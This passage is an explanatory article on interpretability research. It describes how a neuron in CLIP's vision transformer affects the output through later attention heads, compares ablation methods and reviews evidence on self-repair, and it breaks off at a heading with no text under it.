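# Second-order effects of neurons: tracing a neuron's contribution through later attention heads

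## How a neuron can affect a transformer's output

The second-order effect of a neuron is the part of a network's output that comes from that neuron by way of the attention heads in later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this measure in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* to study how CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, arrives at its outputs. The version of CLIP they studied processes images with a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Even a small transformer has tens of thousands of neurons.

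An older way to study a neuron is to find what activates it. In 2021 OpenAI, which built CLIP, studied neurons in one version of the model by generating images that maximize a neuron's activation and by collecting the dataset images that activated it most. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. These methods don't show whether the active neuron pushes the model's final representation toward "spider", also pushes it toward something unrelated, or barely changes it. OpenAI did have some evidence about how neurons affect the output. A "finance" neuron responded to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and forcing it to fire made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. But that version of CLIP was mostly a convolutional network. In a transformer, a neuron's signal can reach the output by many routes, and its measured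 effect depends on which routes one counts.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The model has two encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each ends in a linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) into the same vector space, the joint image-text space, so an image and a sentence both come out as lists of numbers of equal length. The model compares them by cosine similarity, the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

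$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Here $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the vector for image $I$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ is the vector for text $t$. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs, and training raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false pairings. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives about a billion false pairings per step.

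CLIP is trained without a fixed list of categories, but it can still classify images. This is called zero-shot classification. One writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, none of which CLIP used.

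Researchers can measure how much part of CLIP's computation matters by removing it and checking how far zero-shot accuracy drops. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, they can also compare any vector in that space with text, including a vector that represents a single component's contribution.

### The vision transformer

Work on second-order effects concerns the version of the image encoder based on the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built this network in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by applying a standard language transformer to pieces of an image. The network cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The network adds one more token, the class token, which starts from a learned vector that is the same for every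 image. The class token's state after the last layer becomes the representation of the image, and CLIP projects only this final state into the joint space.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The "Base" size of the vision transformer has 12 layers, token vectors of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. An MLP block processes each token separately, with the same weights, so information moves between tokens only in the attention blocks.

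Both kinds of block compute something from the current token vectors and add the result to them, rather than overwriting them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum at each token the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream by applying a matrix to it and writes to it by adding a vector, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, we can always calculate how much of it came from a given component.

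Layer normalisation complicates the derivation because it rescales each token's vector before every block and once more before CLIP's final projection. Gandelsman and colleagues leave it out of their main derivation and restore it in an appendix. Holding the mean and spread of each vector at their values from the actual run reduces layer normalisation to a scaling and a shift, so the output can still be written as a sum of contributions.

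### What a neuron writes and what a head reads

An MLP block multiplies the token vector by one matrix, applies a smooth non-linear function (the GELU) to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the channels in the middle, and its activation is the number in that channel after the non-linearity. The second matrix has one column per neuron, and this column is the neuron's output vector. On token $i$ of image $I$, neuron $n$ in layer $l$ therefore adds to the residual stream

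$$e_i^{l,n}=p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n},$$

where $p$ is the activation and $w$ the output vector. The vector $w$ stays fixed after training. Everything that varies with the image, or from patch to patch, lies in the single number $p$. With 49 patches and a class token, a neuron has 50 activations for each image, and each of them scales the same vector.

An attention head also has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues show can be analyzed separately. The first determines where the head reads. It computes queries and keys from the tokens, and uses them to compute attention weights, which add up to 1 and set how much the receiving token takes from each token. The second part, the value path, determines what the head writes. It applies a fixed linear map, the OV matrix, to what the head reads and adds the result to the receiving token's stream. A head's output at the class token is therefore a weighted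 sum of all the tokens' vectors, each passed through the OV matrix. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is linear in the token vectors, and each token vector is a sum that includes the neuron's term $e_i$. The neuron's share of the head's output is therefore exactly defined and can be traced. A later MLP's output can't be divided this way, because the GELU is nonlinear and acts on the combined input, so the neuron's effect depends on everything else in the stream.

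### The routes from neuron to output

Take a stripped-down case. A neuron adds a signal $s$ to the residual stream, and only two attention heads lie between it and the output: $A$, then $B$ in the layer after. Ignore later MLPs and keep all attention weights at their recorded values. After $A$ has acted, the stream holds $s + As$, where $As$ is what the head makes of the signal. Head $B$ reads this whole sum and adds its own version of it, which leaves

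$$s + As + Bs + BAs.$$

Each term is one path through the network. The signal goes straight to the output, through $A$ alone, through $B$ alone, or through one head and then the other. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion." Real models have many more paths. A neuron followed by two attention layers of 12 heads each has 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads, not counting paths through MLPs.

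| Route | How the neuron's signal travels | Measures that count it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Residual stream of the class token, then the projection | Direct effect, ablation effect |
| One later head, by its value path | The head reads the neuron's vector at any token and writes to the class token, then the projection | Second-order effect, ablation effect |
| A later head's attention weights | The neuron's vector alters queries or keys, so the head reads from different tokens | Ablation effect |
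| Later MLPs | The neuron's vector changes the activations of later neurons | Ablation effect |
| Chains | Several heads or MLPs in a row | Ablation effect |

The direct effect, or first-order effect, is what a neuron adds to the output through the residual stream alone. The second-order effect is the sum of the neuron's contributions that pass through exactly one later attention head on the way to the output. The ablation effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation and recomputes everything downstream.

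Only the class token reaches the projection, so the direct effect depends on one of the neuron's 50 activations. The other 49 are on image patches, where one would expect to find objects such as the spider or the piggy bank. These activations can influence the output only if a later attention head moves their information to the class token. Neurons in the last MLP therefore have no second-order effect, since no head comes after them.

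The ablation effect has other names in the literature. Gandelsman and colleagues call it the "indirect effect", while in causal analysis it is usually called the total effect, as in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of ablations in a language model. The word "indirect" fits better when the intervention changes the input text. This is the case in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in language models, where the neuron is a mediator between text and output. Whatever passes through the neuron is then an indirect effect of the text, but the same quantity is the neuron's total effect when the intervention is on the neuron itself.

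"Second-order" also has two meanings. Elhage and colleagues count only heads, so their second-order terms are those like $BAs$, where a signal passes through the value paths of two heads in turn. Gandelsman and colleagues count the neuron as the first step and a single head as the second, so their second-order effect includes $As$ and $Bs$ but not $BAs$. Elhage and colleagues found that two-head terms contributed little in a two-layer language model without MLPs, though they suspected that such terms matter more in larger models. A result from such a simple model is weak evidence for ignoring chains of heads in CLIP.

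Direct and second-order effects are terms in a sum that one can compute from a single ordinary run of the network. Measuring the ablation effect requires comparing two runs. In the second run, later components may behave differently and even restore part of what was lost, which is called self-repair. In a linear system, the total effect would split exactly into a direct and an indirect part. Transformers are not linear, so the ablation effect does not necessarily equal the sum of the effects traced along separate routes.

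### Mean-ablation and the earlier decomposition of CLIP

Researchers often measure how much a component matters with mean-ablation, in which they replace a quantity with its average over a dataset and see how far the model's accuracy falls. The average is a better substitute than zero because a component may add nearly the same vector for every image, and later stages may rely on that constant. Mean-ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation between images.

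Replacing a neuron's activation inside the network changes the input to every later layer, and the result reflects the ablation effect. A researcher can isolate the effect of one term in the final sum by replacing only that term, which leaves the others unchanged.

The second kind of replacement was the starting point for the work on neurons. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote CLIP's image representation as a sum of direct contributions:

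$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}}$$

$P$ is the projection into the joint space, $Z^0$ is the initial state of the tokens, MSA and MLP are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each of the $L$ layers, and "cls" marks the class token. Mean-ablating the direct contributions of all MLP layers at once in three CLIP models lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smallest model, from 75.25% to 74.12% in the middle one and from 77.95% to 76.30% in the largest. When the direct contributions of the attention layers were mean-ablated from the first layer upward, accuracy barely changed until the ablation reached the last four layers, and then it collapsed.

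An attention term divides further into one contribution for each head and each token that the head reads from. For each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of the middle-sized model, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for short texts whose vectors cover most of what the head writes. Some heads specialised in a recognisable property, such as geographical location, colour or the number of objects. When they kept only the part of each late head's contribution that 60 texts could express, and mean-ablated everything else in the sum, the model still classified 72.77% of images correctly, compared with 75.25% when intact. The late heads therefore supply almost everything in the output that distinguishes ImageNet classes. The sum takes this simple form only for plain vision transformers. According to *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), it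 does not carry over directly to designs in which attention works within windows or grids.

The MLP terms' direct effects are described as nearly constant across images because ablating these terms lowers ImageNet accuracy only slightly. The evidence is slightly narrower than that description, since the test would miss any variation that leaves the top class unchanged. Neurons could also matter through indirect routes, which the test does not measure. The late heads that build the representation read from a residual stream that MLP layers have been adding to since the first layer, so a head may well be using information that came from a neuron. In the preprint of the study, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman and colleagues listed this flow from earlier to later layers among the things they had not analysed.

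## Why direct effects and ablation can miss what a neuron does

A neuron's direct effect is the easiest to compute, but the direct contributions of CLIP's MLP layers barely vary from image to image, so they leave little to interpret. Ablation counts every route from the neuron to the output. Ablating a neuron that carries useful information can still have little effect, because other neurons may carry the same information or later components may change their output to make up part of the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues gave these reasons for introducing the second-order effect. Most of the evidence on compensation comes from attention layers and heads in language models, so applying it to a single neuron in CLIP takes some inference.

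### Direct, indirect and total effect

Causal analysis treats a network as a set of variables in which earlier ones determine later ones. The expression $\mathrm{do}(Z=z')$ means that a researcher sets the variable $Z$ to $z'$, whatever value the network would have computed, and lets the rest of the network run from there. *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses this notation to define three effects. Take $Z$ to be a neuron's activation and $u$ the input. Let $z(u)$ be the activation's ordinary value, $M$ all the other variables between the neuron and the output, $m(u)$ their ordinary values, and $Y$ the output. Then

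$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(u\mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z'))-Y(u)\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(u\mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z',\,M=m(u)))-Y(u)\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(u\mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z(u),\,M=\tilde m))-Y(u)
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is the ablation effect, since everything downstream can change in response. For the direct effect, every other variable stays at its ordinary value, so the change can travel only along the residual stream. For the indirect effect, the neuron keeps its ordinary value while the other variables take their post-ablation values $\tilde m$. McGrath and colleagues took $\tilde m$ from the alternative input that also supplied $z'$. For a single neuron, it makes more sense to use the values that $M$ takes when only the neuron changes, since two inputs differ in many ways besides that neuron's value.

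For a CLIP neuron with output vector $w^{l,n}$, the direct effect of mean-ablation is

$$P\,w^{l,n}\left(\bar p_{\text{cls}}-p_{\text{cls}}(I)\right),$$

with layer normalisation held fixed. Here $p_{\text{cls}}(I)$ is the neuron's activation on the class token and $\bar p_{\text{cls}}$ is its average. If the replacement is zero, the formula gives the neuron's straight contribution to the output with the sign reversed. The second-order effect belongs to the indirect routes, since it passes through a later head.

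A toy model in *The Hydra Effect* shows how a component can have a direct effect but no total effect. A variable $x$ copies the input $u$, and the output is $y=x+f(x,u)$, where $f$ stands for everything downstream. In one version, $f=-x$, so the downstream part always cancels $x$. In the other, $f$ is 0 when $x$ equals $u$ and $u$ otherwise, so the downstream part replaces $x$ when it is ablated. If $u=1$ and $x$ is ablated to 0, both versions have a direct effect of $-1$, an indirect effect of $+1$ and a total effect of 0. However, the intact output is 0 under cancellation and 1 under replacement. The difference comes from what $f$ contributed before the ablation, which was $-1$ in the first version and 0 in the second, so that contribution is needed to tell them apart.

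### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, such as zero or its mean. Zero is the simplest choice, but it removes the neuron's average contribution, which mean-ablation keeps, and it may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Gandelsman and colleagues used a separate mean for each token position when they ablated CLIP's neurons. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation have similar effects for a neuron that seldom fires. If its activation is 5 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.05, so either method removes nearly all of its signal where it fires.

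Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input chosen at random. The component really produces this value, but the value carries the other input's content, and the result depends on which input is drawn. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and still saw large differences between them. Resample ablation also disturbs the activation more than mean-ablation does, by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ on average, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw's deviation from the mean.

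The three methods can remove very different amounts of a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, placed them on one scale for language models that judge whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement with a false one in the same wording. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta=a'-a$. Replacing the activation by $v$ then gives a dose of

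$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero-ablation then gives a dose of $-2$, which pushes the model toward "false" more than the neuron's value on the false statement would. If the mean over the dataset is 2.5, mean-ablation gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the difference in place. The experimenter doesn't choose these doses, and they change from pair to pair.

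An ablation may also do damage simply by disturbing the residual stream. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this in image classifiers by comparing each mean-ablation with a control that shuffled the channels of the same change, keeping its size equal. In MambaVision, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, the ablation and the control lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, differing by at most 0.33 percentage points in any block. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer that is closer to CLIP's image encoder, the ablation lowered accuracy significantly more than the control in five of twelve attention layers, by up to 4.2 points, and significantly less in two. In the first layer, the ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the control by 10.1. So in a plain vision transformer, what an ablation removes does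 matter, but the size of the accuracy drop is a poor guide to how much.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose two neurons each add 1.0 to the score of "boat" for some image, giving it 2.0, and the strongest rival class scores 0.8. If a researcher removes either neuron, "boat" still wins with 1.0. Removing both leaves it with 0, and it loses. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time and counted correct classifications would conclude that neither does anything. In this example of redundancy, the two neurons carry the same information, and nothing downstream reacts when one is removed.

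The score of "boat" still fell by 1.0 each time. When neurons are redundant in this way, removing one doesn't change accuracy, but it does change the output vector, and a researcher can measure that change directly. The exception is when a later component needs only one of the two signals. If a head gives a patch its full attention as soon as either neuron fires there, removing one neuron changes neither the head's output nor the part of the output vector that comes through the head.

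Self-repair is a change in later components that makes up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by its effect on the logit of the correct next token, which is the score a language model gives that token before the scores become probabilities. Take a component whose direct effect adds 0.5 to this logit. If nothing downstream responded, ablating it would cost 0.5. Suppose the logit falls by only 0.2. Then

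$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}=-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3.$$

Later parts of the network have restored 0.3, so the output vector itself moves less than it should, and using a finer measure than accuracy doesn't recover the missing part. Removing several components together helps with both problems, but a researcher must know which ones to group.

### The Hydra effect and erasure

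McGrath and colleagues, who named the Hydra effect, studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each attention and MLP layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked next token. They then resample-ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell.

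For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the favoured token's score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need. Outside the late layers, the ablation effect and the direct effect had little correlation. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recomputed every later layer's direct effect. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the favoured token's score much more than before, while other attention layers hardly changed.

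Across the whole dataset, they summed these downstream changes and compared the sum with the ablated layer's direct effect. The fit was best for attention layer 23, where a linear regression between the two explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not what share of the lost logit it restored. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. It was incomplete for every attention layer past the thirteenth. By contrast, ablating early layers had large total effects although these layers had almost no direct effect, as one would expect of layers whose output later layers use as input.

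Some of the restored logit came from attention layers that increased their contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers, through a mechanism that McGrath and colleagues call erasure. In an ordinary run, these MLPs lower the logit of the model's current top token. If an attention layer stops raising that logit, the MLPs lower it less. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that reads the result and subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the component's direct effect was $x$. The MLPs' share of the restored logit grew with depth, and when layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the restored logit came from reduced erasure.

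Removing the second component in each of these cases gives a different result:

| Case | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: each adds 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Backup: the first adds 0.5; the second adds 0.3 only if the first is gone | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Erasure: the first adds 1.0; the second subtracts 0.7 of it | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

When components are redundant, the score changes from ablating each one add up, and only the predicted class changes abruptly. A backup component seems to do nothing when ablated, unless the component it backs up has already been removed. Some components erase what others write, so ablating them raises the score.

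### Single attention heads

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment on several other models. They measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and found it for many heads in the later layers.

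The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the whole loss on others, so removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. A rule such as "late heads recover 70% of their effect" therefore does not hold for individual tokens.

Some self-repair appeared where no later head or neuron could have caused it, in heads of the last layer. (In the Pythia models, a layer's attention and MLP blocks run side by side, so nothing follows the last layer's heads except the final normalisation.) Normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which gives a smaller factor $S'$ and scales up everything that remains. The change in the correct logit is

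$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the 2% rescaling adds 0.2 to the original logit and increases the loss to 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, an apparent repair of 0.19. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. In one head of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping.

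CLIP similarly rescales its output, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the image vector. If removing a neuron shortens that vector, the division scales up every remaining contribution. This changes the similarity scores but not which class scores highest, since the scaling is the same for every class.

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. A few neurons in the last MLP layer opposed a head's signal before the head was removed, and opposed it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different text. On the tokens where repair of one Pythia-160M head was largest, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairing neurons more than 16% of the time. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each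 direction, and their changes largely cancelled out.

It is unclear why models trained without ablations compensate for them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each correct whatever error remains in the current prediction, so if one component doesn't make its correction, a later one that can make the same correction does. They also note that some well-known heads don't seem replaceable in this way. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can compensate.

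### Backup heads and counterweights

Researchers first saw self-repair in the language model GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues, who first described these heads, suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation because they found self-repair in a model trained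 without dropout.

Any method that uses only the intact network can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that never does anything. Their method ablates each candidate with the name movers in place and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

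Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the contribution that seems to come from backup components switching on was already present. Their experiments are also the closest to the case discussed here, because most of the components they removed or read were single neurons. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's ability to separate true statements from false ones. They then changed those neurons' activations in steps and measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the right answer.

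If a component only switches on after a loss, its contribution should stay flat while the dose is still close to 1 and rise only once enough of the signal is gone. The contributions instead changed almost in a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$, $\lambda$ is the dose and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. It pulls against the signal in the intact model, and it pulls less when the signal shrinks. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The excess of counterweights may not be general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked the later components for their effect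 on words related to truth and falsehood. They also tested a single task at a single token.

Seven of the ten testable heads in the GPT-2 circuit followed the same line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits poorly with the idea of dormant backups, though the two accounts can overlap. Gong and colleagues' proof concerns a backup that does nothing in the intact model, and real backup heads may not be completely inactive. Rushing and Nanda noted that these heads copy names on other kinds of text.

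Which account is right matters when tracing a neuron through an ordinary run. A dormant backup doesn't affect the tracing, because it contributes nothing to the output until the neuron is removed. A counterweight lowers the neuron's net influence in every run, so a method that follows the neuron's signal through attention heads but leaves out later MLPs would count the 1.0 that the neuron sends and miss the 0.7 that later neurons subtract.

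### Neurons and vision models

The strongest sign that later layers in language models routinely oppose earlier ones may not appear in vision transformers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven families of language model, each layer wrote partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so its backup heads must have another cause. Patrawala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found positive similarities between layers in vision transformers. If that holds for CLIP, its layers are less likely to erase everything the previous layer wrote, although a few neurons could still oppose particular signals without changing the average.

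Vision models tolerate the loss of many parts. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia found that removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Scrambled changes of the same size, lined up across blocks in the same way, lowered it by only 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses. Single ablations evidently understate what the blocks contribute together. In CLIP, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports a drop of 33.85 points after ablating groups of nodes that together represent a concept, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random nodes. Neither result separates redundancy from self-repair, because either can make the accuracy loss from a joint ablation larger than the sum of the single losses.

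Evidence on neurons in vision models has the same limit. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, stopped perceiving an object only after 8 to 26% of the neurons in its vision encoder were ablated. Redundancy alone could explain why so many had to be ablated. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) suggests the Hydra effect as a likely reason that some head ablations have little effect, but its experiments did not test this. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) describes MLPs in video transformers that adapt after the loss of important heads, but they adapt through further training. Self-repair, in the sense used here, happens within a single run with fixed weights.

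Training can also affect self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of one name-mover head in GPT-2 small grew as the model trained further on the name-copying task. A self-repair percentage measured on one model and one task is therefore weak evidence about another model.

In CLIP, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 52.3% when Gandelsman and colleagues ablated all of one layer's neurons, but fell to 29.6% when they removed only those neurons' second-order effects. They attribute the difference to self-repair. Duplicate information within the layer can't explain it, since both interventions cover the whole layer, but the researchers did not test self-repair separately from other downstream changes.

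The effect of removing a single neuron is harder to predict. If compensation is proportional to the loss, as Ahmad and colleagues found, later components would cancel about the same fraction of a small loss as of a large one, and the results for heads and layers should roughly apply to single neurons. If compensation begins only when the loss is large enough, removing one of the 3,072 neurons in a layer may never trigger it, and a small effect would more likely be due to redundancy. The evidence for proportional compensation includes single neurons, but so far it comes from language models.

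### The case for ablation

Ablation has the advantage over every other measure here of giving the output that the model actually produces without the neuron. If accuracy stays the same after a neuron is removed, the model can do that task without it, which is all that someone who wants to shrink the model needs to know. Ablation also includes routes that tracing leaves out, such as later MLPs and changes in attention weights. Where a counterweight cancels 70% of a neuron's signal in every run, the ablation effect of 0.3 describes the neuron's net influence better than the traced value of 1.0.

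Compensation is also partial in most cases. Even in the layers of Chinchilla where it was strongest, about 30% of the loss reached the output. Rushing and Nanda point out that mapping a circuit only requires deciding which components matter, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Cutting a large effect by half or more seldom makes it negligible. They are less confident about borderline components, and about narrow kinds of input where compensation may be complete.

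Researchers can also limit which parts of the model respond to an ablation. *HydraHead* (2026), which uses ablation to decide which attention heads can be replaced with more efficient ones, holds the outputs of later attention layers at their ordinary values so that later heads can't compensate. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor, avoiding zero-ablation, or using path patching, which changes a signal along only one chosen route. Each restriction removes some of the compensation but also some of the neuron's real influence, so the result moves from the total effect toward the effect along particular routes.

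To describe a neuron in words, it is reasonable to measure only its effects through the late attention heads. The description should reflect what the neuron itself sends toward the output, and a total effect mixes this with the responses of everything downstream. Measuring the total effect also takes at least one extra run of the network per neuron and image, which is a lot of computation for an encoder with 36,864 neurons. The direct effect avoids both problems, but it barely varies in CLIP.

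## Computing the second-order effect step by step

Computing a neuron's second-order effect requires only the model's weights and the activations and attention weights from one ordinary run of the image encoder. With the attention weights fixed, every step is linear, so the calculation uses only multiplication and addition.

### Deriving the formula

We number the tokens from 0 to $K$, where token 0 is the class token and the others are image patches. On token $i$, neuron $n$ of layer $l$ adds its activation times its output vector, $e_i^{l,n}=p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$, to the residual stream. In each layer of CLIP's transformer, the attention block comes before the MLP block, as *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* describes, so the first heads that can read the neuron's output are in layer $l+1$. Later blocks only add to the residual stream, so $e_i^{l,n}$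 remains one of its terms at every later layer.

Let $z_i$ be the full stream vector at token $i$ when it reaches a later attention layer $l'$. At the class token, that layer's output is

$$\big[\mathrm{MSA}^{l'}\big]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h}W_{VO}^{l',h}\Big(\sum_{i}a_i^{l',h}(I)\,z_i\Big),$$

where the sums run over the layer's heads $h$ and the tokens $i$, $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the weight with which the class token attends to token $i$ in head $h$, and $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ is the head's OV matrix. The other tokens have attention weights too. The formula leaves them out because only the class token reaches the projection.

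To find the neuron's share, split each stream vector into the neuron's part and everything else, $z_i=e_i^{l,n}+r_i$. The head's output splits the same way:

$$\sum_i a_i^{l',h}W_{VO}^{l',h}z_i=\sum_i a_i^{l',h}W_{VO}^{l',h}e_i^{l,n}+\sum_i a_i^{l',h}W_{VO}^{l',h}r_i.$$

The sum containing $e_i^{l,n}$ is what the neuron contributes through this head. Gandelsman and colleagues replace $e_i^{l,n}$ with activation times output vector, apply the projection $P$, and add up the results for every head in every later layer:

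$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i}\big(a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

The second-order effect $\phi_n^l(I)$ is a vector in the joint space, and each neuron has one for every image. Gandelsman and colleagues call this way of studying neurons the "second-order lens", after the logit lens, which projects an intermediate state of a language model directly to its output.

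Everything that depends on the image is in the product $p_i a_i$, which is a single number. The vector $P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$ depends only on the weights, and it is the same for every token. One can therefore add up the numbers over tokens first and multiply by the vector once:

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l',h}s^{l',h}(I)\,v^{l',h},\qquad s^{l',h}(I)=\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I),\qquad v^{l',h}=P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}.$$

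The vector $v$ is the direction in which a head sends the neuron's signal. A researcher can compute it and compare it with texts before running the model on any images.

The number $s$ is a weighted average of the neuron's activations, because a head's attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. It can't exceed the neuron's highest activation on the image, and it approaches that value only if the class token attends mostly to the tokens where the neuron is most active. If a neuron fires strongly on one patch but a head gives that patch almost no weight, almost none of that activation reaches the output through that head. An inactive neuron can have a slightly negative $s$, since the GELU turns some negative inputs into small negative activations, down to about −0.17, and the neuron then has a small effect in the opposite direction.

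### An example with two heads

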